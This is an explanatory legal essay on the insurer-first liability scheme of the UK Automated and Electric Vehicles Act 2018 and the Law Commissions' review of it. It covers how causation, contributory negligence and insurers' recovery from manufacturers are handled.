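# The Law Commissions' automated vehicles review and the insurer-first liability scheme of the 2018 Act

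## How the 2018 Act makes the insurer pay first

Under Part 1 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 (the 2018 Act), when a vehicle that is driving itself causes an accident in Great Britain, its motor insurer compensates the victim and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer or another driver. Parliament passed the Act in July 2018, before any such vehicle was on sale in the United Kingdom, and Part 1 came into force on 21 April 2021. Between 2018 and 2022, two independent bodies that recommend law reform, the Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales (together, the Law Commissions), examined the scheme as part of a wider review of automated vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (the 2024 Act) followed their review and amends the 2018 Act.

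### Ordinary motor claims

Since 1930 the law has required anyone who uses a motor vehicle on the road to have third-party insurance, which covers the driver's liability to other people. That liability normally arises in negligence, so the driver's insurer pays once the victim proves that the driver failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. As the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission explained in their first consultation paper (2018), the system applies only if the driver was at fault. If that driver is uninsured or cannot be traced, the Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB), an industry body, compensates the victim.

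A driver's fault is usually easy and cheap to establish. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent motorist. James Goudkamp argues in *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI* (2024) that courts now ask so much of drivers that negligence on the road is not far from liability without fault. Phillip Morgan observes in *Tort and Autonomous Vehicle Accidents* that most claims settle before trial, and that courts treat a driver's fault as a matter of common sense that requires no expert evidence.

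Ordinary insurance can also compensate victims of mechanical failure, though imperfectly. In the leading case, *Henderson v Henry E Jenkins & Sons* (1970), a lorry's brakes failed and it killed a man. Brake fluid had escaped through a hole that nobody could have seen at the weekly inspections, but the defendants lost because they had not shown that they took all reasonable care. The Law Commissions heard that insurers still pay claims in which a defect may have caused the crash, mainly because it is hard to tell whether the cause was a defect or careless driving. They doubted that insurers would do the same for automated vehicles, because owners cannot be expected to understand faults in the driving system and there is no driver who could be even partly to blame.

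### Why the government chose the insurer

When nobody is driving, the victim has no negligent driver to sue. Only a person or a company can commit a tort, a civil wrong for which courts award damages, so the victim would have to pursue the manufacturer or another business behind the vehicle. The obstacles Goudkamp lists are finding out which company in a corporate group was responsible, enforcing a judgment against a company overseas, and bringing a product liability claim, which is expensive and has a notoriously low success rate. Morgan adds that a vehicle might drive in a way that would count as negligent in a human even though no designer or programmer was at fault and the vehicle was not legally defective. In that case the victim might have no claim against anyone. Most motor claims are also too small to pay for the experts needed to sue a manufacturer.

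The person in the driving seat would also risk going uncompensated. Compulsory insurance does not normally cover drivers for their own injuries. That makes sense when the driver caused the crash, but someone who had properly handed control to the vehicle would be as much a victim as a passenger.

The Department for Transport's *Pathway to Driverless Cars* (July 2016) set out the government's first proposal. The government wanted people hit by automated vehicles to be no worse off than people hit by conventional ones. Officials accepted that claims could easily be left to manufacturers if every vehicle were fully automated. But during the long period of mixed traffic, either the driver or the technology might be at fault, and victims could wait while the two sides argued. The department therefore proposed that the owner's compulsory insurance should also cover the manufacturer's product liability.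 It said at the time that it preferred to keep fault-based liability and existing product liability law rather than introduce strict liability, which does not require proof of fault.

In the same document, the department considered and rejected first-party insurance, under which victims claim on the insurance of the vehicle they are travelling in and the insurers settle responsibility afterwards. The department expected this to raise premiums. Insurers would at first struggle to price the risk, and the insurer that eventually paid could not have controlled the cost of the claim in its early stages. First-party insurance would also have changed every road user's insurance arrangements to accommodate a small number of automated vehicles. The department did not rule out returning to the idea once such vehicles were common.

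The government changed its plan after a consultation that drew 428 responses. The most influential objections came from law firms, and the Department for Transport's *Pathway to driverless cars* (2017), the government's reply, repeated them. Product liability insurance is optional, the law does not control its terms as it does those of motor policies, and claims are possible only in the first ten years of a product's life. Ministers did not want to rewrite product liability law for what would initially be few vehicles, so they adopted a "single insurer model", in which one motor insurer would cover both the driver's use of the vehicle and the automated technology, pay the victim directly, and recover what it could under existing law.

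This was a larger step than the 2016 proposal. Insurers had previously only indemnified somebody else, but now they carried a new liability of their own, which the government described as unconditional apart from a few exceptions. The change also shifted a risk onto people who pay motor premiums in the United Kingdom, who, as Goudkamp notes, bear the cost if an insurer cannot recover from a foreign manufacturer. He thinks the government gave too little thought to other ways of funding compensation, such as a state compensation fund, a tax on the sale of automated vehicles, or a duty on suppliers to insure the vehicles.

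Parliament spent little time on the liability scheme. A first bill fell when Parliament was dissolved in 2017. A second followed later that year, but much of the debate on it concerned charging points for electric cars, the subject of Part 2.

### The Law Commissions' review

The review was to last three years, and the Law Commissions published their first paper less than four months after the Act became law. The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, a government unit, had requested the review, as CMS Law-Now reported in *Release of the first joint preliminary consultation paper on automated vehicles* (2018). The Law Commissions consulted three times: in November 2018 on safety and on civil and criminal liability, then on passenger services and public transport, and in 2020 on a complete regulatory framework. They published their joint report, with 75 recommendations, on 26 January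 2022. On civil liability, they took the insurer-first principle as given. In 2018 they provisionally concluded that the Act supplied the necessary basis for compensating victims, and they asked how it would work: what "caused" means, how to treat a careless victim, what data to keep, and whether product liability law needed reform.

### What section 2 requires

Under section 2(1), the insurer is liable if an automated vehicle, insured at the time, causes an accident while driving itself on a road or other public place in Great Britain, and someone suffers damage as a result, whether or not the policy covers them. The subsection does not mention fault, and both Goudkamp and Morgan call the liability strict. According to the Law Commissions' analysis of responses to the first consultation, however, the insurer Direct Line Group had understood that the usual rules on fault would apply, and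 the claimants' firm Stewarts Law wanted a redraft to guarantee "true strict liability". The disagreement is largely about the word "caused" in the subsection.

The Act does not define "accident", beyond providing that the word includes two or more causally related accidents. Goudkamp gives the example of a vehicle programmed to protect its occupants and run down a pedestrian when a death is unavoidable. It is debatable whether that collision is an accident, because the programmers in effect chose it in advance. Morgan raises the same doubt about a vehicle that a hacker turns into a weapon. The government's 2017 statement that insurers would have to pay for crashes caused by hacking helps the victim in that case. Morgan thinks courts may also treat deliberate harm as an accident if they interpret the word as they do for conventional vehicles.

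The Act as passed defines an "automated vehicle" as one on a list kept by the Secretary of State, a mechanism that the review recommended replacing. For the scheme to apply, the vehicle must also be driving itself at the time of the accident. Under the original definition in section 8(1), a vehicle is driving itself when it is in a mode in which nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it. A listed car therefore moves in and out of the scheme during a single journey, as the person in the driving seat engages the system and takes over again. Goudkamp doubts that the definition covers a car that has parked itself in a dangerous place and then causes a crash, since it is no longer operating. Morgan has a similar doubt about a car standing in traffic with its engine off when another vehicle shunts it into the one in front.

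The monitoring test also excludes some victims of faulty technology from the scheme. Goudkamp imagines a pedestrian struck by a partly automated vehicle whose driver was watching the road as required but had no time to prevent the collision. The insurer is not liable under section 2 because the vehicle needed monitoring, and the driver, who did nothing wrong, is not liable in negligence. The pedestrian can claim only against the manufacturer or another business behind the technology, which is the outcome the Act was meant to avoid.

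How often this will happen depends partly on whether the Act covers vehicles at Level 3 of the scale published by SAE International, an engineering body. At that level the system drives, but a human must respond to a request to take over. The government told the House of Lords that the Act did not apply to Level 3, and Morgan agrees, arguing that such vehicles need monitoring. The Act's wording leaves some room for doubt, since the Law Commissions' summary of their first consultation paper described the Level 3 user as someone who need not monitor the driving environment.

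The vehicle must also be insured. Section 2(2) makes the owner liable instead of the insurer only if the vehicle is exempt from compulsory insurance. The Act's explanatory notes give vehicles owned by local authorities, police bodies and NHS trusts as examples, and the subsection also covers vehicles in the public service of the Crown. A private owner who lets a policy lapse commits an offence but falls outside section 2(2), so the victim has no claim under section 2. The review took up this gap separately. Goudkamp and Morgan both state the rule too broadly, writing as if the owner of any uninsured automated vehicle were liable.

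"Damage" means death, personal injury and most damage to property. It leaves out:

- the automated vehicle itself
- goods carried for hire or reward in the vehicle or its trailer
- property in the custody or control of the insured person (or, for an exempt vehicle, of the person in charge)

The definition also excludes pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury or damage to property. Section 2(4) caps liability for property damage in any one accident at the limit for compulsory motor insurance, which regulations of 2016 set at £1.2 million. Goudkamp and Morgan both give this figure. The Act does not cap liability for death or injury.

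### The person in the driving seat, and altered software

The insurer is liable to "an insured person or any other person", so somebody sitting at the wheel while the car drives itself can claim for their own injuries. They cannot claim if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the vehicle start driving itself when it was not appropriate to do so. Section 2(6) prevents the insurer from limiting or excluding its liability through the terms of the policy, except as section 4 allows.

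Under section 4, a policy may exclude or limit payment to an insured person for an accident that results directly from software alterations the policy prohibits or from a failure to install safety-critical updates. The exclusion for alterations applies if the insured person made them or knew of them. If that person is not the policyholder, such as a family member or employee, they must also have known at the time of the accident that the policy prohibited the alterations. The exclusion for missed updates applies to insured people, whether or not they hold the policy, if they knew or ought reasonably to have known that the updates were safety-critical, meaning that the vehicle would be unsafe to use without them.

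The insurer must still pay pedestrians, and anyone else whom the policy does not insure, in full. It may then recover the money from the insured person at fault to the extent that the policy provides.

Morgan considers the rule on updates too harsh. An owner who misses an update by oversight, because the car is kept in a garage with poor mobile reception, can lose cover as completely as one who deliberately blocks the signal. He also worries about the phrase "ought reasonably to know", because some of the disabled people who could gain most from automated vehicles may find software warnings hard to follow. He would reduce their compensation in proportion to their fault. Goudkamp raises the case of a crash that would have happened anyway but was worse because of the missing update. It is unclear whether section 4 then lets the insurer refuse the whole claim, part of it or none.

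### One policy for the driver and the vehicle

The 2018 Act also amended the Road Traffic Act 1988 so that the policy covering a driver's own liability must also cover the insurer's liability under section 2. If one company insured the driver and another insured the vehicle's automated system, each would gain by blaming the other after a crash, and the victim would have to wait. With a single policy, the same company pays an injured bystander if the vehicle was driving itself or if the driver was driving and at fault. The Law Commissions said in their joint report that the rule was meant to prevent disputes over who was in control.

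Goudkamp replies that considerable scope for dispute remains, and that the Law Commissions seem to have overlooked it. In a collision where the human, if driving, probably drove with reasonable care, the insurer must pay compensation if the vehicle was driving itself, but owes nothing if the human was driving, unless the victim can prove fault. The insurer therefore has every reason to argue that the human was driving. It has the same incentive when the injured claimant is the person in the driving seat, who can recover under section 2 if the vehicle was driving itself but cannot claim on the policy for injuries suffered while driving.

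He is right about the incentives, though the two disputes are unlikely to matter equally. Because courts hold drivers to such a high standard, Morgan expects an insurer facing a bystander's claim to gain only a slight advantage from showing that a human was driving. For the person in the driving seat, whether the vehicle was driving itself can decide the whole claim. Crashes during a handover between the system and the human will be the hardest to resolve, and may require close study of the vehicle's data. The Law Commissions implicitly conceded part of this later in the same chapter, when they said that insurers would need data to verify that a vehicle was driving itself. The single policy prevents a dispute between two insurers, but a claimant may still have to argue with the insurer about who was driving.

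### Are these victims treated too well?

Goudkamp objects more broadly that the Act favours some injured people over others by luck. A pedestrian struck by a car that is driving itself need not prove fault, but one who suffers the same injuries when struck by a human driver must. He asks why compensation should depend on the type of vehicle rather than, for instance, how badly the victim needs the money. The Act may also favour some witnesses. A bystander who suffers psychiatric harm on seeing a stranger run over cannot normally sue a negligent driver, because the courts require a close tie of love and affection with the victim. Section 2 contains no such restriction, so on Goudkamp's reading the bystander could recover from an automated vehicle's insurer. However, claims for property damage under the Act expire after three years, half the usual period.

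Morgan objects that tort law should not favour one technology over another that poses the same risk, a principle he calls "tech-impartiality". If an automated vehicle is as safe as a human driver but its insurer pays for more of its accidents, the law discourages people from using it.

Both scholars suggest one reason for treating the two groups differently, which is that generous compensation may help the public to accept automated vehicles. Morgan mentions the driverless taxis that people have vandalised in San Francisco. A practical reason seems stronger. If these victims had to prove fault, courts would need a standard of careful driving for machines, and would have to apply it with the help of experts in thousands of small claims. Strict liability avoids that expense, and because courts already demand so much of human drivers, it may allow fairly few extra claims to succeed.

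These arguments justify letting people injured by automated vehicles claim without proving fault. They give much less reason to deny the same right to everyone else injured on the road, and the favoured treatment will last for decades if conventional cars disappear as slowly as Goudkamp expects. Morgan suggests that it may be time to apply strict liability to human drivers too. The government heard similar ideas in 2016, when Cycling UK asked for a review of whether civil liability should be presumed in road accidents, and the insurance law professor Robert Merkin and the solicitor Nicholas Bevan called for the whole law on compulsory motor insurance to be repealed and rewritten. Ministers answered that they wanted the minimum changes needed for automated vehicles, and that wider reform could come later.

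## When the vehicle caused the accident, and when the victim shares the blame

A victim can claim from the insurer only if the vehicle caused the accident while driving itself. Under section 8(3) of the 2018 Act, a partial cause is enough, so the insurer can be liable even if another driver, a cyclist or the victim also contributed. The Act does not otherwise define "caused", and Parliament left all other questions of causation to the courts.

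### How courts decide what caused an accident

Courts usually start with the "but for" test, which asks whether the accident would have happened without the vehicle. If it would have happened anyway, the vehicle did not cause it. A claim that passes this test may still fail if the court decides that the link is too remote or that a later event broke it. As the Law Commissions' first consultation paper explained, judges follow no rigid formula. In *Smith v Youth Justice Board* (2010), Lord Justice Sedley called causation "in essence, a question of fairness". Lord Nicholls said in *Kuwait Airways* (2002) that courts often make a value judgment about responsibility, with the purpose of the particular law in mind.

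An older road traffic rule shows how this works. It requires drivers to stop and report an accident that occurs "owing to the presence" of their vehicle, even if they hit nothing and did nothing wrong. In *Quelch v Phipps* (1955), the court applied the rule when a passenger was injured stepping off the open platform of a bus. But Lord Goddard said it would not apply if a pedestrian saw a car coming, stepped back from the kerb and knocked somebody over.

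The Law Commissions drew a similar line for automated vehicles. They thought the insurer would not be liable if a cyclist was so surprised to see one that the cyclist lost control and ran into a pedestrian. But if the vehicle had frightened the cyclist by changing lanes erratically, a court might well find that it partly caused the accident, even without touching anyone. The cases differ only in how well the vehicle was driving, and the Law Commissions accepted that courts cannot completely separate causation from fault.

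### A sudden stop and a collision behind it

The joint report illustrates the difficulty with an example in which an automated vehicle stops unexpectedly, the car behind it also stops, and a third car runs into the second. The automated vehicle has not hit anything. The third consultation paper mentions a similar case with human drivers, from the insurer Allianz, in which a driver skidded to a halt without a collision and two following vehicles collided with each other five to ten seconds later.

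Suppose an automated vehicle brakes suddenly, the car behind it stops, and a third car hits the second, injuring its driver. If "caused" requires only a factual link, the automated vehicle's insurer probably has to pay, because the collision would not have happened without the sudden stop. It makes no difference whether the vehicle braked for a child in the road or for a shadow that its sensors mistook for an obstacle. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the third driver if that driver was following too closely or not paying attention. The third driver may also be able to claim for their own injuries, with a reduction for carelessness. Even if a factual link is enough, a court might decide that the third driver's carelessness was the real cause.

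If "caused" implies some fault in the driving, liability depends on why the automated vehicle stopped. If it braked for a child, it drove well, so its insurer owes nothing and the injured driver must claim against the third driver in negligence, often successfully. But if the third car slid on ice that its driver could not have anticipated, nobody was at fault and the victim receives nothing. If the automated vehicle braked for a shadow, its insurer is liable. But the victim may need the vehicle's data and an expert to prove it, and the Act was meant to spare victims that kind of dispute.

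### Accidents that the vehicle could not avoid

The same uncertainty arises when the vehicle does hit something. The first consultation paper gives the example of an automated vehicle that swerves to avoid an erratic cyclist and hits a parked car. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders (SMMT), the industry's trade body, asked why the law should treat this differently from a human driver doing the same, particularly if a collision was physically unavoidable. A human who swerved reasonably would not be liable to the owner of the parked car. On the factual reading, the automated vehicle's insurer would be liable, and it would be unlikely to recover the money from a cyclist who had no means to pay.

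In another of the paper's examples, a human driver runs into the back of an automated vehicle and pushes it into the car in front. Although the automated vehicle has done nothing wrong, its insurer might have to pay the owner of the car in front and then recover the money from the careless driver's insurer. But section 8(3) defines "accident" to include causally related accidents, so a court could instead treat the two impacts as one accident and hold that the automated vehicle did not cause it.

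If the careless driver is insured, the interpretation of "caused" mainly affects how many steps it takes for the right insurer to pay, but if the driver is uninsured, it determines who bears the loss. The Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates victims of uninsured drivers, typically does not pay when another insurer is liable, so a wide interpretation would leave the automated vehicle's insurer with the loss. The Law Commissions expected disputes between such insurers and the Bureau.

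The factual reading fits the Act better. Section 2 does not require fault, and section 6(3), which deals with careless victims, treats the vehicle's "behaviour" as fault whether or not the behaviour was bad. The purpose of the scheme also supports this reading. In criminal law, the Supreme Court held in *R v Hughes* (2013) that an uninsured driver does not cause a death without some element of fault in the driving. But the Law Commissions thought that courts applying section 2 would probably focus less on fault and more on compensating victims, though they declined to predict the result of any particular case.

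### Guidance or case law?

In their first consultation, the Law Commissions asked whether causation needed guidance or could be left to the courts. According to their analysis of the responses, 39 of the 80 people and organisations that addressed the question wanted guidance, 33 preferred to leave the matter to the courts and eight had no firm view. Twelve of the 13 insurers wanted guidance. Among legal respondents, seven wanted guidance and nine, mainly professional groups, preferred to leave the matter to the courts.

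Insurers mostly argued that they could not price an undefined risk. The Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research, the insurers' vehicle research centre, said that leaving the question to the courts might make premiums less accurate. NFU Mutual, which insures many farmers, was concerned about cost and delay, especially in low-value claims. The Forum of Insurance Lawyers doubted that judges could rely on common sense, since nobody yet knows what it would suggest about such new technology.

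The Bar Council and Scotland's senior judges, by contrast, saw deciding causation as ordinary work for the courts. The barrister Alex Glassbrook argued that a court looking back at established facts would do better than an official trying to predict them. The law firm DAC Beachcroft pointed out that no list of scenarios could be complete.

Guidance would not have settled the main disagreement, because Direct Line Group and Stewarts Law wanted opposite answers on fault. Stewarts Law feared that insurers would refuse to pay whenever the vehicle could not have avoided the accident, and it blamed the words "partly caused" in section 8(3). But those words seem to help victims, since they extend the insurer's liability. An insurer that refused to pay on that ground would be relying on the word "caused" itself.

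Parliament could have decided whether the owner of the parked car should be paid before any accident happened, because that is a question of policy. The lawyers' case for leaving matters to the courts is much stronger for questions that depend on the facts, such as whether a collision ten seconds after a sudden stop is too remote.

### Reducing a careless victim's compensation

Under the Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945, a court reduces a careless claimant's damages by whatever it considers just and equitable given the claimant's share of responsibility. The 1945 Act applies when the claimant and somebody else were both at fault. That creates a problem for section 2 claims, because the insurer is not at fault and pays only because the 2018 Act makes it liable.

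Sections 3(1) and 6(3) deal with the problem in several steps:

1. The court asks whether the victim to any extent caused the accident, or the damage resulting from it. A passenger who did not wear a seat belt may have caused part of the damage without causing the accident.
2. If so, section 3(1) tells the court to imagine that the victim is suing someone other than the insurer or the vehicle's owner.
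3. Section 6(3) tells the court to treat the vehicle's behaviour as the fault of the insurer, or of the owner if the owner is the one liable.
4. The court works out what reduction the 1945 Act would produce on those assumptions, and takes it off the insurer's bill.

Suppose an automated vehicle hits a cyclist who is riding at night without lights. The cyclist's injuries and other losses come to £200,000. If the court decides that a 25% reduction is fair, the insurer pays £150,000.

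The Act does not make clear how the court should arrive at 25%. The two assumptions conflict because one involves a claim against somebody else and the other treats the insurer as at fault. Goudkamp considers section 3(1) seriously defective because it does not identify the other person, and he adds that such a person may not exist. His best guess is that the section means a hypothetical human motorist who drove in the same way as the vehicle.

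The Law Commissions saw a danger in comparing the vehicle with a human driver. A human would struggle to see an unlit cyclist, so a court might put much of the blame on the cyclist. But many automated vehicles use lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light and can detect a cyclist in the dark. The missing lights may have made almost no difference to the vehicle. If the court deducted 50% instead of 25% because a human would have struggled to see the cyclist, the cyclist would lose another £50,000.

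Cycling UK raised a related worry in the third consultation. According to the Law Commissions' analysis of the responses, it said that insurers already routinely blame injured cyclists for not wearing helmets or high-visibility clothing, without evidence that either would have made a difference. The charity suspected that many cyclists accept lower settlements because their solicitors warn them of the risk of disputing this. Bright clothing makes even less difference to a sensor that does not rely on visible light, but a cyclist might need technical evidence to prove that.

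### If no human could have avoided the collision

Suppose the unlit cyclist came out of a dark side road and no human driver would have seen them in time. If the imaginary defendant in section 3(1) is a careful human driver, the cyclist's claim against that driver would fail. The 1945 Act would not apply, because only the cyclist was at fault, so there would be no reduction for the court to copy. On this very literal reading, the insurer would pay the full £200,000, and the cyclist would recover more because a human driver would have been blameless.

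Section 6(3) suggests a very different answer. It treats the vehicle's behaviour as fault, so the 1945 Act applies. The court must then divide responsibility between a cyclist without lights and a vehicle that drove as well as any human could have. It might assign nearly all of the responsibility to the cyclist, who would then receive very little compensation.

In its response to the first consultation, the law firm Allen & Overy proposed a more sensible comparison, in which the court could ask what a reasonably competent driver would have done with the same information as the vehicle. If lidar had detected the cyclist in time to brake, the vehicle would bear a substantial share of the responsibility even though a human would have seen nothing. This standard reflects what the technology can do, but the parties would need to establish what the sensors detected and when. Another firm, Kennedys,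 expected judges to find the standard of a human driver easier to apply, and warned that doing so could be unfair.

It is also unclear whether a court can reduce the compensation to nothing. Judges have made 100% reductions in some workplace cases, including *Jayes v IMI (Kynoch)* (1985), but later decisions criticised the practice. A leading Scottish textbook argues that the 1945 Act does not allow it, because a person who is solely responsible does not "share" responsibility with anybody. Allen & Overy agreed that contributory negligence should never defeat a claim entirely. The firm argued that if another road user was wholly responsible, the vehicle did not cause the accident and the insurer was never liable.

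Section 3(2) weakens that last argument. It describes an accident that the vehicle "caused" but that was "wholly due" to the negligence of the person in charge. Parliament evidently thought that both could be true of the same accident. If so, a vehicle may still have caused an accident that was entirely a cyclist's fault.

### The person who should not have switched the system on

Section 3(2) applies only to the person in charge of the vehicle, a phrase the Act does not define. That person gets nothing if their careless decision to engage the system was the whole cause of the accident. This might apply to someone who engages a motorway system on a narrow country lane and is hurt when the car fails to take a bend. Passengers and people outside the car can still claim.

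If the person's negligence was only part of the cause, they can still recover part of their loss. Johnson (2023) explains in *Insurance and the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* that the insurer can then reduce the payment for contributory negligence. Suppose the driver on the country lane suffered a loss of £200,000, and the system also failed to brake for a parked lorry it should have detected. If the court held the driver half responsible, the insurer would pay £100,000. A claimant might also argue that the accident was not wholly their own doing because a well-designed system would have refused to start on such a road.

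Section 3(2) covers only the decision to let the vehicle begin driving itself. It does not apply to someone who engages the system properly but then ignores a request to take over. Any reduction for that mistake would have to come from section 3(1), provided the vehicle was still driving itself when it crashed.

The legal academics James Marson and Katy Ferris told the Law Commissions that section 3(2) should be reconsidered because it lets insurers escape some of their liability. BMW had earlier asked for guidance on when responsibility for an accident passes from the system to the person in charge.

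### "Good enough for now"

Few respondents praised the drafting of the provisions on careless victims. Of the 79 who addressed it in the first consultation, 29 thought it was clear enough, 31 thought it was not and 19 gave other answers. One respondent, Andrew Catlin, called it "confusing and borderline anthropomorphic". Most insurers were satisfied because they thought the intention was reasonably clear, even if the words were not. Scotland's senior judges wanted a new provision that did not depend on the 1945 Act, and repeated the request in the third consultation.

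The SMMT suggested a smaller change: deleting the words in section 3(1) about a claim against a person other than the insurer or owner. This looks like an improvement, because the court would no longer have to imagine a different defendant, and section 6(3) would still supply the fault that the 1945 Act requires. But it would leave open whether the court should judge the vehicle by human standards.

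In their third consultation paper, the Law Commissions provisionally concluded that the Act was "good enough for now" because it adequately served its main purpose of compensating victims without undue legal wrangling. They said nobody could foresee every accident, or how courts would apply legal tests to events that had not yet occurred. They asked whether people agreed that the provisions on causation and contributory negligence were adequate for the time being, and that the government should review them once there was experience of real claims.

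Of the 58 people and organisations that answered, 38 (66%) agreed, five (9%) disagreed and 15 (26%) gave other responses. This is good evidence of support for waiting, but weaker evidence that people liked the law as it stood, since the question combined the two. The insurer AXA, for example, agreed that the provisions were adequate but thought further changes would probably be necessary. Many others who agreed still wanted guidance. The International Underwriting Association asked for worked examples of accidents, and the SMMT wanted the safety regulator to issue guidance and update it as real cases arose.

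Lawyers for injured people objected most strongly. Stewarts Law warned that relying on the courts would leave "many victims fighting lengthy and costly legal battles" while insurers tested what the Act meant. The Law Commissions' summary of the responses recorded a similar concern that unclear law favours insurers, because they have far greater resources than claimants. NFU Mutual, an insurer, asked whether the government really intended people to receive compensation because an automated vehicle was involved, when victims of a conventional accident where no driver was at fault might get nothing.

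The joint report kept to the provisional view and made no recommendation on either subject. The Law Commissions thought it unhelpful to speculate without any experience of real claims. They hoped the government would act quickly if disputes delayed compensation or prevented insurers from setting prices.

Goudkamp finds this surprising, and describes the provisions on contributory negligence as an embarrassment because of their complexity. He thinks Parliament should have accepted that a court cannot compare the victim's fault with the insurer's when the insurer has none. He offers two alternatives:

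- **Drop the defence.** The unlit cyclist would receive the full £200,000. Goudkamp considers this consistent with the generous treatment that the Act gives victims elsewhere. It would also widen the gap between them and people hit by conventional cars, and motorists would pay for it through their premiums.
- **Judge only the claimant's conduct.** The court would ask how far the cyclist fell short of the care that a reasonable cyclist would take, and set the reduction accordingly. If it chose 25%, the cyclist would receive £150,000 whatever sensors the vehicle had. The court would not need to imagine a human driver, but the cyclist would lose the same amount even if the missing lights had played only a small part in the collision.

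The decision to wait is easier to defend for causation than for contributory negligence. Real accidents will show which disputes about causation are common, and judges are used to developing the law case by case. But the problem with the contributory negligence provision is already clear from its wording, because section 3(1) refers to a person it does not identify. Parliament could correct that, or adopt either of Goudkamp's alternatives, without knowing more about how automated vehicles behave.

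Waiting for the courts also works only if claims reach them. When Goudkamp wrote in 2024, no court had interpreted Part 1, and no vehicle it could apply to was on sale in the United Kingdom. Once such vehicles are common, most disputes are likely to involve modest sums and to settle, as ordinary motor claims do. The Law Commissions' summary of their third paper includes a hypothetical version of the three-car accident in which six people claim for whiplash. An insurer and six claimants with minor injuries have little reason to pay for an appeal to decide what "caused" means, so the uncertainty could affect settlements for years before a senior court resolves it.

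## How insurers recover their money from manufacturers and others

Section 5 of the 2018 Act lets the insurer claim against anyone else liable for the accident. The Law Commissions call this a secondary claim. The insurer can bring it once a judgment, an arbitration award or an enforceable agreement fixes the amount the insurer owes. Anyone else liable to the victim is then under "the same liability" to the insurer, which has two years to bring its claim.

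Section 6(5) removes the insurer's right to ask another wrongdoer for a contribution, so an insurer can normally recover its money only under section 5. The Law Commissions' joint report suggests that an insurer might also be able to bring the other wrongdoer into the victim's case before it ends, which would avoid litigating the same accident twice. In England, however, this depends on the contribution statute that section 6(5) excludes, so insurers cannot count on being able to do so.

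### The cyclist's £150,000

Suppose the insurer has paid £150,000 to the cyclist who was riding without lights, after a 25% reduction from £200,000. It sues the manufacturer because it believes the car should have detected the cyclist. The insurer must prove whatever the cyclist would have had to prove. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, it must show that the car was defective, meaning less safe than people are generally entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the injuries. It has to show that the manufacturer was careless only if it sues in negligence instead.

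The amount it recovers depends on what the manufacturer would have owed the cyclist. A court may assess the cyclist's share of the blame differently from the original settlement:

- If the court also makes a 25% reduction, the manufacturer owes £150,000 and the insurer recovers everything it paid.
- If the court makes a 50% reduction, the manufacturer owes £100,000 and the insurer bears the other £50,000.
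- If the court makes a 10% reduction, the manufacturer owes £180,000. The insurer keeps £150,000 and must pass the extra £30,000 to the cyclist.
- If the insurer cannot prove a defect or negligence, it recovers nothing.

The insurer and the cyclist cannot between them recover more than the manufacturer's total liability.

Claims against other drivers should work much as they do now, since the insurer only has to prove ordinary negligence. Claims against manufacturers are harder, because section 5 does not create a new standard of fault or defect for them. The insurer can recover only if existing law makes someone else liable.

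Insurers cannot avoid some of these losses, because a vehicle can cause an accident while driving well, and there may be nobody to recover the money from. Leaving the insurer with the loss is harder to justify when the vehicle drove badly but the law makes that too difficult to prove.

### Problems with the 1987 Act

The 1987 Act implemented a 1985 EU directive whose drafters did not have software in mind. It is unclear whether the Act covers software that a company sends to a vehicle over the air, without a disc or other physical medium. According to a 2019 post on the Oxford Law Blogs, a software developer is the producer of a product only if it supplies the software together with hardware.

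In the cyclist's case, the car might have detected unlit cyclists reliably when it was sold, but become worse at it after an update two years later. The manufacturer could argue that the car was safe when supplied and that the update was not a product. The insurer would then have to rely on negligence.

Proving the defect is another obstacle. Even an expert may be unable to explain why an opaque algorithm failed to recognise a bicycle, and the insurer must also show that this failure caused the collision. The manufacturer may reply that nobody is entitled to expect a car to avoid every cyclist without lights. A finding by the safety regulator might help the insurer. The Law Commissions thought that a fine against the company behind a vehicle for breaching safety requirements would be highly influential in a civil claim, though not decisive.

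Even if the insurer proves a defect, the manufacturer can use the "development risks" defence. It escapes liability under the 1987 Act if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when it put the product into circulation. New driving systems may fail in ways that no one has seen before, so manufacturers are likely to use this defence.

Product liability claims are also subject to a 10-year limit, which runs from when the product was last put into circulation. If a 12-year-old automated car injures a cyclist, its insurer must pay but can no longer claim against the manufacturer under the 1987 Act.

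Another mismatch is that the 1987 Act covers only certain property damage and excludes business property, whereas section 2 of the 2018 Act does not distinguish between business and private property. An insurer that pays for damage to a shopfront or a delivery van therefore cannot use the 1987 Act to recover that cost.

### Why the Law Commissions did not propose a fix for vehicles

In their first consultation, the Law Commissions asked whether the 1987 Act needed review as it applies to defective software in automated vehicles. According to the Oxford post, 61% of respondents, many of them insurers and legal advisers, wanted the project to include one. The post called the eventual decision a missed opportunity. The solicitor Nicholas Bevan (2019), in *Law Commission Consultation on Automated Vehicles*, also supported a review. He inferred that the question was mainly about insurers' secondary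 claims, since the 2018 Act already gave victims a more direct route to compensation.

The Law Commissions treated the problem as less urgent for much the same reason. They expected few individuals to sue manufacturers, and they looked to regulators to set safety standards and to the criminal law to deal with serious wrongdoing. The remaining disputes would be between insurers and manufacturers, who the Law Commissions expected would often settle out of court.

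The Law Commissions also wanted one set of rules for all products. Software causes similar problems in medical devices and household appliances, and a special rule for cars would leave other industries under different law. In their third consultation, they proposed a general review of product liability outside the automated vehicles project. Of the 60 people and organisations that answered, 42 (70%) agreed, three (5%) disagreed and 15 (25%) gave other responses. In Recommendation 71, the Commissions therefore asked the government to review product liability as a whole, including the 1987 Act, in light of emerging technologies.

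The case for consistency is strong, but the expectation that insurers and manufacturers will settle is less reassuring, because they will negotiate based on what they think a court would decide. A manufacturer can offer little or nothing if it knows that the insurer will struggle to prove a defect, or that the claim is too small to justify hiring an expert.

Motorists would then bear the cost through their premiums. Goudkamp's objection about foreign manufacturers applies just as much to a British company that the insurer cannot successfully sue. Premiums may still put some pressure on manufacturers, because buyers may avoid models that are expensive to insure. That pressure is slower and less precise than making the manufacturer pay for a particular defect.

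The objection is weaker for driverless taxis and other commercial fleets. According to Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles*, fleet policies will typically cover vehicles that don't need anyone ready to take over. A large fleet operator can bargain with the manufacturer over who bears the cost of accidents, which a private motorist cannot do.

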